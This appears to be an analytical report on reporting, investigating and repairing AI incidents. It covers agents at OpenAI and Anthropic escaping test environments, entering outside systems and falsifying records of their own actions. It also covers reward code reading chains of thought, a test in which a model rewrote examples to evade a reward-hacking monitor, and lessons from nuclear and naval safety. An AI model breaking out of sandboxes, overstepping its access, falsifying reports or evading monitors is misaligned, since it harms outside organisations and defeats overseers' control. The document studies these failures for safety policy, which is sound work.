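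Complex cases include those that affect outsiders. OpenAI said it would have treated the Hugging Face incident as one of these, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Tom's Hardware noted that the company intends to publish an initial notice on such cases as soon as possible. However, the policy sets a deadline for reporting embarrassing behaviour inside OpenAI's own systems but not for reporting a break-in at another organisation. This difference makes sense because cases involving outsiders take longer to understand, but the people waiting for news of them have more at stake.

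OpenAI published six reports with the policy. Based on the discovery dates in Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, it published the report on the most recent incident 38 days after discovery, and the reports on those discovered on May 25 after 114 days. Twelve business days is much shorter than either delay. The reports did not mention the Medicare incident, which OpenAI had known about for at least five weeks.

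OpenAI has also had to respond to discoveries by others. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), the company did not confirm that its agents had taken over wikis until Reuters had reported on the German one. Hashim wrote that researchers at the nonprofit Transluce published evidence of OpenAI agents trying to get into websites from March 6 until as late as September 16. If the last date is right, the behaviour continued for two months after the Hugging Face break-in.

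At the October hearing, Kwon promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and keep them updated. He said the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). That starting point looks a little late. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that one of the cases OpenAI published in September, in which a model uploaded a file to cite it, dated from October 2025.

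By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The search that led to those notices covers about 50 petabytes of data, and OpenAI said it was costing more than $500,000 a day. Few outside bodies could repeat it, so the public depends heavily on the company's willingness to search for past incidents and disclose them.

### What the law requires

Ordinary data-breach laws do not fit these events well. They usually require the organisation that lost personal data to notify the people affected, because lawmakers did not expect intruders to report themselves. Here the intruder's owner knew more than the victim did, and the victim had lost no personal data, so the briefing for Australia's minister said that the Medicare breach had no regulatory implications.

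Newer laws put reporting duties directly on AI developers. They include California's SB 53, enacted as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's RAISE Act, which follows it closely. The EU's AI Act sets a general duty for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, gives the details.

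| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Must causes be analysed? | Do near misses count? | Who receives and checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No, a short plain description is enough | Only in the deception case | The state's Office of Emergency Services; the attorney general can seek penalties |
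| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same list | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | No | Only in the deception case | An office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" | Not in detail, but possible corrective measures must be reported | No | The European Commission's AI Office |
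| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm; 5 for a cybersecurity breach | Yes, including failures of safeguards | Only as patterns connected with a serious incident | The AI Office |

None of the four requires a developer to tell the injured party. SB 53 reports are also exempt from California's public-records law, so a victim could not use that law to get one.

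The thresholds would have excluded most of the events in this section. Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face or Services Australia, and the damage was far below the billion dollars that California requires for a catastrophic risk. The deception clause comes closest to applying, because some agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified records of their own actions. But OpenAI, which would decide whether to report, could argue that this did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

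Europe's code has the most useful deadline for this kind of case. OpenAI would have easily met the code's five-day limit with Hugging Face but missed it by more than three weeks with Services Australia. However, it is doubtful that the code applies to either case. The AI Act mainly governs models that a company has placed on the European market, and both the Medicare model and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack were internal. Rules tied to release will not cover the period before it, when, on the evidence of 2026, models run with the fewest safeguards.

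California's legislators dropped a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 before passing it. State senator Josh Becker now proposes a Frontier AI Safety Act that would require major developers to spend a set share of their research budgets on safety, report that spending and have it independently verified, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). Verifying that spending would not show whether a company had reported its incidents.

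On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The auditor could check whether a company reports the incidents it finds, if the company includes its incident log in the audit. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so a company that left the log out would face embarrassment at most.

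Mandatory reporting may come sooner in Australia, where the government is considering a scheme for AI-related cyber incidents and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the October inquiry that they would welcome such a scheme. Their support is believable because a common rule would expose their competitors too. In the US Senate, Democrats Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced an Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

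Under a workable reporting rule, the deadline would start to run when a developer has good reason to think its model entered a system without permission, whatever the damage. The first notice could be three lines long and go to the victim and to one national contact point staffed at all hours. A later report could explain the causes. Near misses could go into a confidential log, since making companies publish each one would give their staff a reason to stop looking for them.

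### A standing investigator

A report gives the authorities only the developer's own account, so some people want a public body that could investigate incidents independently. Their usual model is the NTSB, the US air-crash investigator, which neither regulates airlines nor decides who must pay damages.

The NTSB has relatively few staff and relies on a "party system". After a crash, it invites organisations with relevant expertise, such as the airline, the makers of the aircraft and its engines, and the pilots' union, to become parties to the investigation. Each party sends technical staff to join NTSB-led working groups on subjects such as engines or flight recorders. The groups collect and record the facts. Lawyers and insurers' representatives may not take part, and parties may not release information about the investigation without the NTSB's approval.

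After that, the company experts have a smaller role. Parties can submit their own view of the cause, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the board's members vote on the probable cause. US law bars the use of the board's report in lawsuits for damages but allows the use of its factual records. This protection addresses much of the conflict described earlier between learning from a data breach and staying silent for fear of a lawsuit.

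Under this system, the investigators of the Hugging Face incident would have chosen the dates and questions, reversing the terms that METR accepted. OpenAI's engineers would have explained the package store and the training runs as parties to the investigation, alongside Hugging Face and the store's maker.

A weakness of the party system is that the people with the best knowledge have the most to lose. RAND's *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a study of the NTSB, made this criticism and urged the agency to draw more on independent experts. The problem would be worse in AI because only a handful of people may understand how a particular model was trained, and most of them work for its developer. An aircraft engine, by contrast, has been through certification, and engineers at universities and rival firms understand how it works.

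Another objection to making competitors parties to an investigation is that they would see each other's trade secrets. An AI board could instead recruit specialists from industry for fixed terms, though it would struggle to match their pay. OpenAI's search of its old transcripts, at $500,000 a day, would cost more than $180 million over a year, while the NTSB's entire budget was about $140 million in 2024. A public board would so have to require developers to run searches to its specification and then test samples of the results, much as METR did.

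Investigations may also be too slow. NTSB investigations commonly take a year or more, by which time a developer may have retired the model. But the board publishes preliminary facts within weeks and can issue urgent recommendations before it finishes, and an AI investigator could do the same. It would also need a threshold for taking cases, because no board could investigate what happened at each of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI has notified. A reasonable starting threshold would be unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems by several agents or for more than a day.

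The United States has tried something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 with members from government and industry, examined several major breaches. It had no subpoena power, and in January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies. A bipartisan bill would now create a review board for both cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The earlier board's history suggests checking whether the bill lets the new board compel evidence and gives its members fixed terms that an administration cannot cut short.

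## Checking that the repair holds

A public board could compel evidence and publish causes, but the developer would still have to make the repairs, and repairs can fail. The package store that OpenAI rebuilt in July 2026 kept its agents off the internet for less than two days. Investigators therefore need to judge which repairs are likely to last and later check whether they have.

### Strong and weak actions

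Hospitals have a simple tool for judging repairs in advance. In 2015 the US National Patient Safety Foundation published RCA2, a guide to investigating medical accidents whose name stands for "root cause analysis" with a second A, for action. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) now distributes it. Part of the guide, IHI's *Action Hierarchy Tool*, ranks corrective actions by how much they rely on people remembering to do the right thing:

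- Weaker actions rely on it heavily. They include double checks, warning labels, new policies and training.
- Intermediate actions make the right thing easier to do. A standard format for handing a patient over to the next shift is one example.
- Stronger actions remove the hazard, or change the system so that the mistake becomes difficult or impossible.

IHI recommends at least one strong or intermediate action for every cause. Weaker actions are often necessary and can serve as a stopgap, but they are unlikely to be enough alone. The hospital that twice implanted the wrong lens had responded to the first case mainly with a protocol, training and a poster.

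Most hospital investigations don't recommend actions near the top of this ranking. For *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (2025), Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues read 300 investigations of very serious incidents at 56 Australian health services. Root cause analysis was the most common method, used in 39% of them. The researchers rated 43% of the recommendations weak and 51% medium, leaving about 6% strong. One of their examples of a strong action was changing an electronic record so that only doctors above a certain rank could alter the criteria for an emergency call.

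These ratings describe how well an action should work, but the researchers did not measure whether it did. There is little evidence on whether such actions work. *Exploring the "Black Box" of Recommendation Generation*, a review of hospital investigations, covered 11 studies, none with comprehensive data on whether incidents recurred. In one of them, by Kellogg and colleagues, similar incidents recurred despite repeated investigations. According to *Rebuilding trust in just culture*, the investigations in that study most often led to training and reinforcement of existing policy.

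Results were more encouraging in another study in the review, where local managers rated 277 completed actions and said that 84% had made things better or much better and none had made them worse. But managers have reasons to rate their own hospital's repairs favorably. The case for the hierarchy therefore rests more on what is known about human memory than on counts of accidents prevented. AI developers could produce better evidence, because they can repeat a test thousands of times with and without a repair.

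### Sorting the repairs of August 2026

The table applies the hierarchy to the main actions that OpenAI announced on August 26 and Anthropic on August 31. The ratings are approximate, since the categories were designed for hospitals.

| Company | Action | Strength | Reason | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Technical controls that keep high-risk runs off the internet, including by indirect routes | Strong | Nobody has to remember anything | Partly in place |
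| OpenAI | Risky code runs in virtual machines behind two separate network barriers | Strong | One barrier can fail without letting an agent out | Partly in place |
| OpenAI | Monitors that read models' reasoning and page staff | Intermediate | They act after the behaviour starts, and partly through people | Running on training and tests of leading models, but not on all work with tools |
| OpenAI | Automated attacks on its own systems to find weaknesses | Intermediate | Somebody still has to fix what they find | Early assessments under way |
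| OpenAI | Severity triggers, named owners and clearer authority | Weak | People must know the policy and follow it | In development |
| Anthropic | A classifier that blocks an attempted escape and ends the task | Strong | It acts before the command runs, if it recognises the attempt | Running |
| Anthropic | Sturdier isolation for high-risk cyber tests | Strong | It works without staff's attention | Done for internal tests |
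| Anthropic | Repairing or withdrawing training tasks that reward cheating | Strong | It removes one source of the behaviour | Continuing; began before the incidents |
| Anthropic | Safety practices for outside testers | Weak | Each organisation has to keep its promise | In force |
| Anthropic | Prompts that state what is off limits | Weak | They are reminders, though addressed to a model | In force |
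| Anthropic | Tighter criteria for dismissing a monitor's warning | Weak | Staff can still misjudge | Under way |

Both companies chose strong actions for the technical faults. OpenAI's weakest response was to the organisational fault, the failure to tell the leaders of incident response about the late May sighting. OpenAI announced only a protocol for sightings by staff, as opposed to alerts from monitors. A stronger repair would automatically pause a run whenever an employee reported a sighting, until someone outside the project cleared it.

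OpenAI listed its security and monitoring measures under the heading "Changes made", although it was still developing several of them. Anyone checking the repairs would need to know which measures were running, on which systems and since when.

Anthropic's practices for outside testers include a sealed test environment, a check of the seal before every evaluation, and confirmation that each task can be solved. These are good engineering controls, but they can become weak because Anthropic can only ask other organisations to adopt them. It could strengthen them by refusing to connect an unreleased model to any test environment that had not passed an automatic check.

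Monitors are hard to rank because their value depends on what they miss. Anthropic tested a key part of the system that monitors its training for reward hacking. It caught about 90% of a set of realistic examples often enough to raise a severe alert. Researchers then had the model Claude Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor reliably detected. After up to ten rounds, in which the model could read the monitor's reasoning, about 40% no longer raised a severe alert. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically harsh because it does not train its models against these monitors.

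The hierarchy also has a gap when the hazard is an AI agent, because an agent, unlike a slippery floor, can look for ways around a barrier. In *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, METR's Ajeya Cotra told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments was a "losing battle", since agents would be much more capable in six months. A barrier that is strong today can therefore become weak even if nobody changes it, so a lasting repair also has to change what the agents try to do.

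Anthropic trained a model on 80 real training environments that earlier models had cheated in, or that reviewers had found could be cheated. In simulations, with another model imitating the tools, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. This comes close to the training experiment that could test OpenAI's explanation of its own agents' behaviour. It shows that rewarding cheating can produce the behaviour, which makes repairing training tasks a strong action, but it doesn't show how much such tasks contributed to any particular incident.

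Repairing training environments at scale is hard. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing them faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the ones in use as faulty, and reinstated those only after repair. Even so, it found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the monitors' warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training longer than they should have been.

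### The pauses and the event of September 20

Both companies also paused some training while they made repairs. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks in August, and Anthropic's, which affected unreleased models, lasted several weeks. A pause prevents harm only while it is in effect, so its lasting value depends on what has changed by the time work restarts.

On September 20, 25 days after OpenAI published its plan, an agent in one of its training runs got past a network filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. The Press Trust of India reported this in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the run, then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any other use of them with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which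 agents had probed US government websites.

The event is directly relevant to OpenAI's strongest repair, which was to close the routes from research systems to the internet. If the new controls already covered that run, one of them failed within weeks and would need a better design. If they did not, OpenAI restarted training before finishing the repair and would need a stricter rule on restarting. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing which controls were active on the run that day.

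Stopping the run was still an improvement on OpenAI's response to the June 27 alert.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Outsiders cannot check a company's confidence, and OpenAI was presumably also confident before it restarted in August. Anthropic's terms for restarting were more specific. By the end of August it had resumed most of its reinforcement learning, but some high-risk environments were to stay paused until people had reviewed them, and others until an updated classifier was ready. An auditor could check whether Anthropic had met these terms, though Anthropic still judged this for itself. A good restart rule would also name a test that the repaired system must pass and a person outside the training team to confirm the result.

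### When the scoring code could read the reasoning

A fault in Anthropic's training tools shows what can happen when nobody checks for an entire type of fault. Anthropic tries to keep reward code, which scores models during reinforcement learning, from accessing their chain of thought. If a model earned higher scores for reasoning that looked good, it might learn to hide its actual reasoning, and investigators would lose some of their best evidence.

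In a 2026 assessment of the risks from Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to chains of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it went unnoticed through more than one generation of models. Anthropic found the error itself and traced it to several misconfigurations. Anthropic was uncertain how much the error had changed the final model's reasoning, but thought it had plausibly affected the model's ability to reason out of sight or keep secrets.

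Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argued that Anthropic should have changed its process when it previously found a separate, much smaller exposure in Opus 4.6. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.) Redwood's explanation, which it labeled speculation, was that many groups had built training environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for keeping the reasoning hidden in all of them. Redwood also noted that Anthropic's safety case did not rely heavily on readable reasoning, and Redwood did not treat the errors as typical of the company's safety work.

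Redwood thought that reading 100 random samples of what the reward code received would probably have revealed the larger fault. The arithmetic supports this. If a share p of episodes is exposed, the chance that n random samples include at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Case | Share exposed | Chance that 100 samples include one | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | Over 99.9% | 36 |
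| GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model | 1.5% | 78% | About 200 |
| Earlier fault in Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01% | Under 1% | 30,000 or more |

A person can read 36 samples in an afternoon, but finding the earlier fault would have required an automatic check. These figures hold only if the reader knows to look for exposed reasoning and the samples represent the whole of training. Redwood noted that the earlier fault was concentrated near the end of training, so inspectors should sample that stage separately.

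OpenAI made a similar mistake. It built a system to detect this kind of exposure, ran it over past training, and found that graders, the models that score attempts, had been able to read chains of thought during the training of some recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined OpenAI's account before publication. Redwood had earlier praised OpenAI for seemingly avoiding the problem, so outside impressions of a clean record were not reliable until someone searched.

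OpenAI argued that the exposure had probably done little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also retrained one affected model, GPT-5.4 Instant, without the fault and got the same result on that measure, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking in this way.

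Redwood mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of its added concern. Its remaining doubt was about rare behaviour. Suppose a model mentioned wanting power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and graders marked it down only then. The penalty would apply to 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in a million. OpenAI's measurements would probably miss that, yet in a very large training run it might be enough to teach the model to stop mentioning such goals. Redwood put the chance of something like this at perhaps 3%. Redwood's reviewers also had to ask for crucial information missing from the first draft, which OpenAI then added.

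Anthropic's repair has been incomplete or slow to show results. The company overhauled its training environments during the April freeze and added technical measures against exposure. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company's August risk report still put the exposure at 2.7% of episodes or more for two later models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. That is about a third of the earlier share, but the target is below 0.1%. The figure measures the old fault if those episodes came before the overhaul, but if some came after it, the repair reduced the fault without removing it.

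Even a complete fix to the code would not fix the models already trained with the faulty version. Developers also train new models partly on transcripts from older ones, so a tendency to leave things out of the reasoning could pass to models that were not trained with the faulty code. The incident record should therefore list every affected model and every later model trained on an affected model's output.

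### Closing the case

A developer should keep an incident open until it has done four things:

1. Run a test that fails before the repair and passes after it. For exposed reasoning, Redwood proposed altering the chain of thought in random transcripts, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether the score moves by more than its normal variation. With the fault present it should sometimes move, and after the repair it should not. For agents, Anthropic has added a pre-release test based on its own incidents, a misconfigured security exercise that has no permitted solution.

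Engineers must not train the model on the test itself, or it may learn to pass without changing its behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic develops a repair against a simple test that recreates the problem, trains the model on different examples, and holds back its monitoring as a final check.

2. Name an owner outside the team that made the repair. The hospital guide also keeps people who were directly involved in an event out of its analysis, according to *RCAs become RCA2s under new NPSF guidelines* (2015). An AI developer will need the repairing engineers to explain their work, but someone else should decide whether it is finished, and should have the authority to reopen the case or keep a system paused. The same guidelines call for reporting back to whoever first raised the problem. At OpenAI, that would include the team that saw the message board in May, whose members could say whether the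 repair covers what they saw.

Few developers have an obvious body to request an independent review in serious cases. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

3. Search for the same fault elsewhere. Investigators should look for the assumption that failed, because the symptoms may differ. Anthropic began the search that uncovered its own models' break-ins on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. A letter from Rep. Casar's office argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. The assumption that had failed was that the test environments were sealed.

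Anthropic also assumed that its filters against biological weapons were running wherever they were needed. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that they were off for contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. A search for safeguards that are switched off might have found that gap in days.

4. Set a date for review. ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), written for hospital risk managers, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the final analysis meeting, and an audit to confirm that staff have kept to the changes for 12 to 18 months.

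The less often a fault used to occur, the longer a team must wait to tell whether the repair worked. If the fault occurred at random about once every T months and the repair did nothing, the chance of seeing no case in t months is e^(−t/T), which falls to 5% when t is about three times T. For a fault that used to appear every four months, the team therefore needs a year without a case before the absence is good evidence that the repair worked. For a fault that appeared once in two years, it needs six years.

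An AI developer will usually have replaced the model long before then, so it should count runs instead of months. If agents used to break out once in 100,000 comparable runs, about 300,000 runs without a breakout would be good evidence that the repair had helped. The developer should restart the count and repeat the test for each more capable model, because a barrier that held against one model may not hold against its successor.

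## How nuclear, naval and space programmes investigated failure under secrecy

AI developers usually replace a model before anyone can tell whether a repair has lasted. Some older nuclear, naval and space programmes ran the same dangerous equipment for decades, often in secret. Enough of their records are now public to show who knew about a fault and whether the lesson reached the next site at risk.

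### Oak Ridge and the rules without reasons

During the Second World War the United States restricted what each group working on its atomic bomb knew about the rest of the project. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, designed the weapon, while plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the form of uranium that can explode. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that the senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, that the workers under them did not know what they were doing at all, and that the Army wanted to keep it that way.

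If too much uranium-235 comes together, a chain reaction starts by itself and gives off radiation that can kill people nearby. The Army saw no danger because a bomb needed about 20 kilograms and the plant would never hold that much purified material. It did not know that water slows neutrons, the particles that carry the reaction, and that slow neutrons are far more effective. Feynman said that less than a hundredth of that amount was enough in water. He exaggerated, since the accepted minimum is about 800 grams, or a twenty-fifth of the amount for a bomb, but the Army's reasoning was still badly wrong.

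An unrelated problem revealed the danger of an accidental chain reaction at Oak Ridge. The plant kept mismeasuring uranium-235 despite written instructions from Los Alamos, and the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going to see why. The Army objected at first, because its policy was to keep Los Alamos's information in one place. Inside the plant, Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way, and they saw no reason not to.

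Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, had two groups calculate how much material could safely come together, then sent Feynman with the results. Feynman found the plant in a worse state than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed boxes stacked in one room but not those on the other side of the wall. The problems could be fixed simply by adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and spacing out the boxes.

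The colonel in charge at Oak Ridge wanted Feynman to give the staff rules without explaining neutrons. Feynman replied that people could not follow the rules unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. Oppenheimer had told him to make the second point if the right technical people were missing from the meeting. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The engineers then set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plant. Months later Feynman pointed to a symbol on their blueprints, not knowing what it meant, and asked what would happen if that valve stuck. The engineers traced the pipes and found a fault, which they could recognise only because someone had told them what to look for.

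Feynman told this story decades later as a humorous anecdote with himself as the hero. The National Park Service confirms that he worked briefly on nuclear safety at Oak Ridge, and the historian Alex Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, calls accidental chain reactions at the enrichment plants "a non-trivial concern". These sources support his account of the visit and the hazard, but not the dialogue or the colonel's five-minute decision.

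The Manhattan Project was not careless about safety in general. According to the Nuclear Museum, it had 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries between January 1943 and June 1945, about 62% below the level in private industry. Experienced builders understood the dangers of falls and machinery, but only people in another compartment of the project understood slow neutrons. Even that knowledge did not always prevent accidents. Soon after the war, accidental chain reactions killed two scientists at Los Alamos, where people understood the danger best.

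Feynman also saw explanation help the technicians who ran punch-card calculating machines at Los Alamos. They solved three problems in nine months without being told what the numbers meant. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them, they solved nine in three months. The team had also changed leaders and started running several problems at once, so the explanation cannot account for all of the ninefold increase in speed.

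### Windscale and the 30-year wait

On October 10, 1957, staff at Windscale, in north-west England, were fighting a fire in a reactor that made plutonium for British weapons. The Los Angeles Times article *British Nuclear Accident Cover-up Stirs Controversy* reported that the fire burned for 16 hours and released contaminated particles believed to have caused dozens of fatal cancers.

The UK Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the Windscale plant, announced an investigation on October 15 and put Sir William Penney in charge. According to the introduction to the reprinted *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile on 10 October 1957*, his committee sat from October 17 to 25, interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits. It reported to the Authority's chairman on October 26, 16 days after the accident.

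The committee, whose members are listed by the National Archives, was only partly independent. Penney belonged to the Authority's own board and had led the design of the bombs that needed Windscale's plutonium. A second member was deputy director of the Authority's research centre at Harwell, and the Authority's secretary kept the committee's records. The other two members were university engineering professors. People like these could start within a week because they already had the clearances and the knowledge, but they were less likely to ask whether the weapons programme had pushed the reactor too hard.

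In Parliament on October 29, 1957, an MP complained that the public had learned of the accident many hours late (Hansard, *HC Deb 29 October 1957 vol 575 cc32-6*). Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, replied that he was asking the Medical Research Council to look into public health separately, as the Authority had suggested.

On November 8 Macmillan told MPs that he was anxious to give them the fullest possible information. They received a "less technical version" of Penney's report, prepared by Penney's committee, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 08 November 1957 vol 577 cc465-8* (1957). The government did not release the full report until January 1988. Learning on Screen's catalogue entry *Windscale accident papers released* (1988) summarises a broadcast from that month, which reported that Macmillan had ordered the rewriting after warnings that the original would damage public confidence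 in the nuclear industry. A spokesman for the Authority told reporters that fear of public opinion had been the lesser motive. Macmillan was also trying at the time to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States.

It is less clear than the word "cover-up" suggests that the secrecy prevented learning. The Authority had the full findings within 16 days, and the reactor most obviously at risk, a second one of the same type on the same site, never ran again. The people who lost out were outside the Authority. Residents, MPs and anyone running a similar reactor abroad could not check the public version against the original until 30 years later.

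### Leningrad, Ignalina and Chernobyl

In the Soviet Union, officials withheld the cause of an accident from the plants that needed to know it. The plants used the RBMK, a type of power reactor in which water boils as it passes through the core. The RBMK had two serious faults:

- Under some conditions, more steam in the core made the chain reaction faster, which made more steam. The effect was stronger when operators had withdrawn most of the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the reaction.
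- The control rods could briefly do the opposite of their job. Each had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, and when a rod was fully out, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. A descending rod pushed this water aside. Because graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, the reaction in the lower core sped up before the absorbing part arrived.

An RBMK reactor near Leningrad had an accident on November 30, 1975, and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in a fuel channel. But in May 1976 a government commission recommended that the designers study a faster emergency shutdown system, which makes sense only if its members suspected the design. A later Soviet commission concluded that the 1976 commission had understood the real cause, and that those in charge of running RBMK plants never learned it. The International Atomic Energy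 Agency published the later commission's findings in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which the agency's advisory group revised its earlier account of the Chernobyl disaster.

The plants did get a new rule requiring operators to keep the equivalent of at least 15 control rods in the core and to shut the reactor down if they could not. Anatoly Dyatlov, Chernobyl's deputy chief engineer, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff there and at other plants thought the rule was for spreading power evenly through the core. Dyatlov supervised the test that ended in the disaster and went to prison for it, so he had reason to stress what the staff did not know. But the IAEA's group also found that operators were unaware of the rule's importance for safety.

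Chernobyl's operators were given an operating limit without the reason for it, an arrangement that Feynman had refused at Oak Ridge. The control room had no dial to show whether the reactor was within the limit, and a computer about 50 metres away took 10 to 15 minutes to work it out. On April 25, 1986, the day before the explosion, operators ran Unit 4 below the limit for more than six hours when they should have shut it down. The Soviet commission assumed that they broke the rule deliberately. Operators who thought the limit was about convenience had less reason to obey it than if they had known that it kept the emergency shutdown system working.

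The fault in the rods came to light in late 1983, when engineers were starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4 itself. This time the chief design engineer informed the other RBMK plants and recommended that they fully withdraw no more than 150 rods and keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core. Nobody imposed the limit, and according to the IAEA's group the matter was apparently forgotten. Many people seem to have believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise.

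The recommendation was also weak. The Soviet commission pointed out that operators could have followed it while keeping the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core, far below the existing minimum of 15. An outside reviewer with a copy of the operating rules could have spotted the contradiction.

At 01:23:40 on April 26, 1986, an operator pressed the emergency stop button on Chernobyl's Unit 4 while the reactor had the equivalent of about eight control rods in its core. The IAEA's group judged that the descending rods had probably been a decisive factor in the reactor's destruction, though it was not certain what had started the power surge. Within about six weeks, the designers announced repairs that doubled the minimum to 30 rods and prevented operators from fully withdrawing most of them. Engineers had proposed many of these changes years earlier.

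Concealment continued after the accident. Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna in August 1986 that the operators were to blame, and did not mention the rods. The IAEA's group found this plausible and largely repeated it. Western analysts then had trouble reproducing the power surge from the published figures, looked for another mechanism and identified the rods. Soviet experts first acknowledged the rods' effect in 1987, and the IAEA's group published its correction in 1992. The group still thought the operators had acted badly, above all by changing the test on the spot when the reactor was not in its planned condition.

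The group called independent technical review a cornerstone of safety and wrote that such a review would surely have exposed the design faults. But according to its own report, people inside the Soviet system had already found the faults in 1976 and again in 1983. This suggests that they lacked a reviewer who could forbid a reactor to run until the designers had repaired it. The group noted that the Soviet regulator was neither independent nor able to enforce its own rules.

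### SUBSAFE and the loss of USS Thresher

The US Navy also builds its submarines in secret, but it reviewed the loss of USS Thresher very differently. Thresher, the first of a new class of nuclear submarines, sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, with 129 men on board. According to NAVSEA, the command that builds and maintains the Navy's ships, the Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could go until it understood the loss.

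A naval Court of Inquiry investigated the loss of USS Thresher, and a congressional committee held hearings. *45th Anniversary Of The Loss Of USS Thresher* (Eccles, 2008) reports their most probable explanation, that a seawater pipe failed and flooded the engine room. On December 20, 1963, the Navy set up the SUBSAFE programme to carry out the recommendations.

SUBSAFE covers the parts that keep the sea out of a submarine and those that let the submarine surface after flooding. The Navy has to document each of these parts from manufacture to installation. NAVSEA says the records can include the quarry a metal came from. A submarine needs certification that its materials and the work done on it meet the requirements.

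The programme also keeps the manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule from setting its safety requirements. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told a US House committee that his office was the authority for SUBSAFE's technical requirements. A separate safety office audits the work. Leveson, an MIT safety engineer, also describes the programme in *Engineering a Safer World*. The manager may choose only from options the technical authority has already accepted, so schedule pressure can lead to a cheaper safe design but should not lead to an unsafe one.

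The auditors all work for the Navy, so their review is independent of the project but not of the institution. Secrecy does little harm to the review because the auditors have clearance to see the designs. The public cannot see the designs and has to rely on the results.

Those results nearly worsened in the mid-1980s. Sullivan told the committee that reviews at the time found complacency after years of success, and that people had begun to treat requirements as goals. The Navy, which had by then created the separate safety office, tightened the programme again. The people who checked the programme therefore contributed to SUBSAFE's record, along with the original rules.

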